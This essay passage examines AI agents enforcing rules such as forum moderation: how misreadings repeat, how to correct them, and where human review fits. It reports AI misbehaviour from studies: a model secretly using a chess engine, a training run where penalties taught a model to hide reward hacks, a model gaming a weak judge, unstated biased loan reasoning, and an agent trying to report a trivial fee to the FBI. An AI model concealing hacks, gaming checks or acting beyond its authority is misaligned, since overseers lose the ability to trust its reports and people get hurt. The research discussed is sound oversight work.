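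Drivers should still get their money back, as *Owen* suggests. Powell's complaint about paying for unpredictable rulings is weaker here, because the authority is only returning money it was never owed. Liability for further losses is harder to justify without fault. A volunteer who runs a small forum can easily restore a post, but might stop moderating if every honest mistake could lead to a claim for damages.

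Blame may also fall on whichever person was closest to the machine. After an Uber self-driving test car was in a fatal crash in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Investigators found that the driver had been distracted, so the charge had some basis. It would be much less fair to blame a moderator who has ten seconds to approve each of the agent's removals. Nobody can check a post against a rulebook in that time, so the owners who set the pace should answer for the mistakes that get through.

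## What should be corrected after a misreading?

When the forum's owners learn that their agent was wrong to remove "What is the strangest advice a doctor ever gave you?", they can restore the post in seconds. But the agent may have removed two hundred other doctor stories for the same reason, and it will keep removing them. The owners also need to check the other decisions based on the same reading, as well as the rule and the agent itself. "The agent" here includes the model, its prompt and any tools it uses, such as a translator.

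The appeals team should first settle what the rule means, as *Saucier* once required of courts. Until it does, nobody can tell what needs correcting.

### Six mistakes on one forum

| What happened | The decision | Other decisions | The rule | The agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It mistranslated a Spanish post | Restore the post | Check other Spanish posts | Keep | Fix the translation |
| It read "advice" to cover funny stories | Restore the post | Restore other stories | Keep | Correct the reading |
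| It applied a badly written rule | Restore the post | Restore harmless posts | Rewrite | Give it the new text |
| It applied last month's rule | Restore the post | Check removals since the change | Keep | Give it the current text |
| It removed the statin post, which the appeals team later allowed | Restore the post | Restore similar posts | Add the ruling | Give it the ruling |
| It removed the ibuprofen post because it thought the rule banned every mention of medicine | Keep the post down | Check everything removed on that reading | Keep | Correct the reading |

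The agent understood the rule correctly when it removed the Spanish post, so rewriting the rule would not help. How widely the owners need to look for other mistakes depends on what went wrong in the translation. If the translator regularly turns stories into requests, it has probably harmed many people, but an error on one unusual phrase may have harmed nobody else.

After the agent's mistake about stories, the owners might want to add "Stories about past advice are welcome" to the public rule. That makes sense if members are confused too. If only the agent misreads the rule, the sentence belongs in its prompt, because clarifying the public rule every time an agent misreads it would soon make it too long to read.

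The agent did what the owners asked when it applied their badly written rule. Training it to be less literal could make it second-guess clear rules, so the owners should rewrite the rule and check that the new wording means what they want.

Changing the wording can be enough to correct a misreading. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated a test in which OpenAI's model Astra played chess after a prompt said the test would measure "your ability". Astra used a chess engine in all 20 runs. Hoang thought a model trained to use tools could plausibly count them as part of its ability, and added a definition that limited "your own ability" to the model's own reasoning. Astra then didn't use the engine in any of five runs. Someone who blamed the model for using the engine might have trained it to avoid tools, which would have made it worse at other work. But Astra also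 never disclosed in its final answers that it had used the engine, and the unclear phrase doesn't explain that very well.

In the case of the outdated rule, the owners only have to restore posts that the agent removed after they narrowed the rule, because the posts it removed earlier broke the rule in force at the time. The owners should also fix how rule changes reach the agent, perhaps by having it load the rule from the forum's public page each time.

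The agent's reading of the rule in the statin case was defensible, so the owners don't need to fix how it interprets rules in general. They may still want to change when it asks for help, if it had time to ask and didn't. The ibuprofen case is the easiest to overlook, because the removal was correct and no appeal would succeed. The owners would discover the misreading only if someone examined the agent's reasons or the member with a new job in a pharmacy complained.

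### Why misreadings repeat

Suppose an agent decides 100,000 cases in a year, and 3 percent of them are doctor stories. If it makes random mistakes in 1 percent of cases, it gets about 1,000 wrong. Only about 30 of those are doctor stories, and the mistakes go in both directions, because the agent removes some harmless posts and leaves some harmful ones up. If it instead misreads the advice rule, it can get up to 3,000 cases wrong, all of them doctor stories and all in the same direction.

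An agent whose only fault is that misreading is right 97 percent of the time, which could look fine in a monthly summary even though the agent could be wrong every time for members who tell doctor stories.

The two kinds of error also differ in what the owners learn from finding one. If errors are random, finding one wrongly removed doctor story doesn't change the 1 percent chance that the next is a mistake, so the owners would have to review about 100 more to find another. If the agent consistently applies a misreading, nearly every similar story they review will be a mistake, and they have to look at 3,000 cases instead of 100,000.

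Appeals alone will not restore all the wrongly removed posts. If 5 percent of the 3,000 affected members appeal and the owners grant every appeal, they restore 150 posts and leave 2,850 down. The members who did not appeal have the same claim to their posts. Once the first appeal succeeds, the owners know that the reading was wrong and can easily find out whom else it affected, so leaving the other posts down is no longer an innocent mistake.

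A deployer that discovers a misreading should look for every decision it could have changed and correct the wrong ones without waiting for complaints. Under Robodebt, the Australian government instead kept billing other people on the basis of averaged income after it lost individual cases over that method.

The main objection to correcting old decisions is that decisions have to become final at some point. Courts are often reluctant to reopen old cases when a later ruling changes the accepted meaning of a law, because witnesses forget and people have relied on the outcome. This objection has some force against restoring a joke to a forum conversation that ended three years ago, but much less against refunding a fine or lifting a ban that still keeps someone out. Automated enforcers also usually leave records, so finding the affected cases takes less work than a retrial would, and the effort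 put into it should depend on what people lost.

### How to find the other cases

Searching an agent's explanations for the mistaken reading can miss affected cases, because explanations can leave out what decided the case. *Do models say what they learn?* describes a small chat model trained to approve loans on simple biased grounds, such as approving every Canadian applicant. The model learned to decide by nationality but rarely mentioned it in its reasoning. Searching its explanations for the word "Canadian" would have missed most of the affected applications.

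A better method is to correct the agent, run it again on the old posts and have a person check those where the result changes. The human check is needed partly because some results will change by chance. Rerunning the agent also finds posts that it wrongly left up. If it had read an exception too broadly, harmful posts would have stayed on the forum, and the people who wrote them would probably not have appealed.

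Other penalties may depend on the same mistake. Suppose the forum suspends anyone who has three posts removed, and a member was suspended over two doctor stories and one real violation. Once the stories are restored, the member has only one violation and should get the account back too. The owners should also check whether they have used any of the wrongful removals as examples in the agent's prompt or as training data, because those could teach the corrected agent the old reading again.

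### Can a corrected reading be reasonable again?

When a forum's owners correct an agent's misreading, they can give the correction to every copy of the agent there with one edit. Once they have had a fair chance to do so, the old reading can no longer be reasonable in any of those copies, because a careful agent would have had the correction and followed it. A human moderator who hasn't heard about a colleague's correction could make the same mistake and still have a good excuse.

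If one copy missed the edit because of a technical fault, that copy would have an excuse, like the agent with last month's rule, but the deployed system as a whole would not. The owners should answer for the removals, since getting the ruling to every copy was their job.

A correction applies only as far as the ruling behind it. A ruling that members may ask about other people's statins does not settle whether they may post photographs of their own prescriptions. It also does not bind another forum with the same rule, whose owners may never hear of it. If the misreading came from the model's training, only the company that built the model can fix it for everyone, so forum owners should report it to that company.

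An agent may not follow a sentence added to its prompt, so the owners should test the change on the doctor stories and on posts that the agent should still remove. An agent that has been told stories are welcome might leave up "My doctor doubled my dose, should I do the same with my son's?" If no wording works, the owners can take this rule away from the agent and let it enforce the others.

### Penalties that teach concealment

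The company that builds a model can also correct it through further training. In reinforcement learning, a scoring system rates the model's outputs, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. But if the score depends partly on what the model writes about its own conduct, a penalty for mistakes can also penalize revealing them, and the model can score higher by writing less about what it did.

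Google saw this happen by accident. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacks (ways to score well without properly doing the task) also reached the model's written reasoning. In the passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Google reports that words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent during training, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end.

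If the number of hacks also rose by 26 percent, then every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to 46. The number mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80, so anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking.

In a comparable run whose scoring no longer included the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the concealment, although Google compared only a small number of runs and measured hacking indirectly. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the accident in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

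A forum agent could learn the same habit. Suppose it writes, "The rule may not cover stories, but I will remove this one to be safe." If its developer lowers its score for sentences like this, it may keep removing stories but stop writing the sentence, and the owners would lose their best warning that its reading of the rule was doubtful.

Penalising the wrongful removal itself is safer, as long as the developer does not measure wrongful removals by counting successful appeals. An agent trained on that count could improve its score by removing posts from new members, who seldom appeal. The developer should instead have people check a random sample of decisions.

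### Training models to confess

OpenAI has tried to give models an incentive to report their own failures. Its *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that could produce a second output, called a confession, after its main answer. The confession lists every instruction the answer should have followed, whether it followed each one, and any ambiguities or difficult judgement calls.

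A separate model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness, and this score doesn't affect the score for the main answer. A model that cheats and admits it therefore keeps any reward it gained by cheating and earns another for the admission. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in.

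A model could try to fool the confession judge as well, but Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is usually easier. In their example, a programming task is so hard that the model has a 10 percent chance of solving it and a 50 percent chance of fooling the task's judge with a fake solution, so cheating earns more reward. Lying again in the confession might also work 50 percent of the time, but the model can instead show how it cheated, which is easy to check. If the confession judge accepts an honest confession more than half the time, honesty earns more reward.

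OpenAI tested this with a deliberately weak judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write text whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length, and the judge caught fewer and fewer failures. The same judge scored the confessions, yet by the end of training the model was confessing to nearly all its failures.

Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions without confessing in an average of 4.4 percent of cases. This percentage seems to be of all cases, including those where the model behaved well. If the model broke its instructions in half of them, it failed to confess to nearly 9 percent of its violations.

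OpenAI found that almost all the failures its model did not confess happened when the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realise it had made a mistake. AI enforcers usually misread rules under the same conditions. An agent that sincerely reads "advice" to include funny stories will report that it followed the advice rule. Confessions should therefore be much better at catching an agent that knowingly uses the rule as a pretext than one that sincerely misreads it.

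They could still help indirectly. To list its instructions, the agent has to state how it reads them, and an owner who sees "remove posts that ask for stories about professional advice" will notice the problem at once. The statin post might also appear in the list of ambiguities. Barak and colleagues warn that a model may answer honestly only the questions people think to ask, so the owners should ask directly what the rule permits as well as what it forbids.

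The owners also have to keep the bargain. If they retrain the agent to avoid whatever it confesses to, the retraining may start to penalize confession, and the agent could learn to stop confessing. They can use a confession to restore posts or reword a prompt without creating that incentive.

### Who should hear the appeal?

Members will report some misreadings that neither tests nor confessions reveal, but their reports help only if the reviewer can recognize the mistake. An agent that reviews its own removal of a doctor story will probably uphold it. A different model is a better reviewer, but even models from different companies share many mistakes, so some appeals should go to a person.

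European law partly requires this. Under Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, online platforms must reverse a decision without undue delay if a complaint shows it was wrong, and must give reasons for their answer. Article 20(6) requires suitably qualified people to supervise decisions on complaints, which platforms may not leave entirely to software.

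This rule covers complaints, so a platform may still let software make the original decision. The wording is also unclear about how much a person has to do. A reviewer who approves one of the agent's recommendations every ten seconds is arguably supervising it, but would catch few misreadings. The Article doesn't require a platform that has lost one appeal to look for similar cases.

Because misreadings repeat, proper human review may take less work than it seems. If 150 members appeal over doctor stories, one person can spend half an hour on the first appeal, decide what the rule means and write that down. Software can then find the other 149 appeals and the 2,850 removals that nobody contested, while the person checks a sample. This approach seems closer to the purpose of Article 20(6) than a quick human glance at each appeal.

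The reviewer should see the post and the rule before the agent's argument, because a tired reviewer might accept an argument they would never have thought of alone.

Outside reviewers can find patterns as well as individual mistakes. In the year to March 2026, the Appeals Centre disagreed with platforms in 52 percent of the removals it could review, but in 65 percent of those made under policies on restricted goods and services. It also disagreed with 70 percent of decisions to leave up posts that users had reported as hate speech. Although these figures are not error rates, platforms can use them to decide which policies to examine first. The centre could seldom review account suspensions, because platforms did not supply the content in the vast majority of those cases.

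### What an agent may enforce alone

An appeal comes after the harm, so the owners also need to decide what the agent may do without asking anyone, and the natural starting point is the penalty's severity. In *Fair Moderation Process*, Husovec (2024) partly agrees that people should have stronger procedural rights against heavier measures, with a structured process for closing an account and much less for labelling a post as sensitive. The same scale could apply before the decision. An agent might label or temporarily hide posts on its own, while a person confirms permanent bans.

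How easily the owners can undo a penalty matters as much as how severe it is. They can fully restore a hidden post, but they can't restore the customers a shopkeeper lost during a month without an account. A fine can only be partly undone, because a refund returns the money but doesn't make up for the weeks someone went without it. A traffic authority should therefore have a lawyer confirm its reading of a rule before it issues the first fine, though the lawyer doesn't need to see every fine.

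The owners should also limit how many times the agent can apply a reading before a person checks it. About 58 of the 3,000 doctor stories arrive each week. If a person looks at 10 of every 50 removals under the advice rule, and a fifth of those removals are doctor stories, the first check has about an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of including at least one. The misreading would then probably affect a few dozen posts in total, and the checks would take a few minutes each week.

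Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that no responsible company director or public official could approve an agent without limits on its authority and a way to revoke it. They reason that deployers can already foresee that agents will exceed their instructions, even if nobody can predict how. They also want safeguards beyond a company's own controls, including a registry that ties each agent to a legally responsible person. That is a lot to ask of a small forum, but the basic requirement is easy to meet, since the forum's owners only need a switch that stops removals under one rule.

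Reporting someone to the authorities is especially hard to undo. The owners can withdraw a report, but the police may already have searched a house. An agent can also become an enforcer without anyone giving it the job, like the vending machine agent that tried to report a $2 fee to the FBI.

*Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to basically rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation, at least for now. Anthropic's reasons are that Claude's judgement is not yet good enough, that mistakes could do serious harm, and that society has not yet set up ways to handle such reports. Claude may still raise a concern with the people it works for, refuse to take part, or use a reporting channel that an authorised person has opened to it.

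The constitution's absolute prohibitions work in a similar way. They forbid Claude to help with a biological weapons attack, for example, but do not direct it to prevent every such attack. Anthropic accepts that this has unattractive results in some cases, in return for predictable behaviour.

The restriction on reporting is sensible while misreadings remain common, because every copy of a model could make the same false accusation. Its drawback is that if Claude correctly recognises a serious crime and the people it works for ignore its warning, Claude can refuse to help them, but the victims may never find out.
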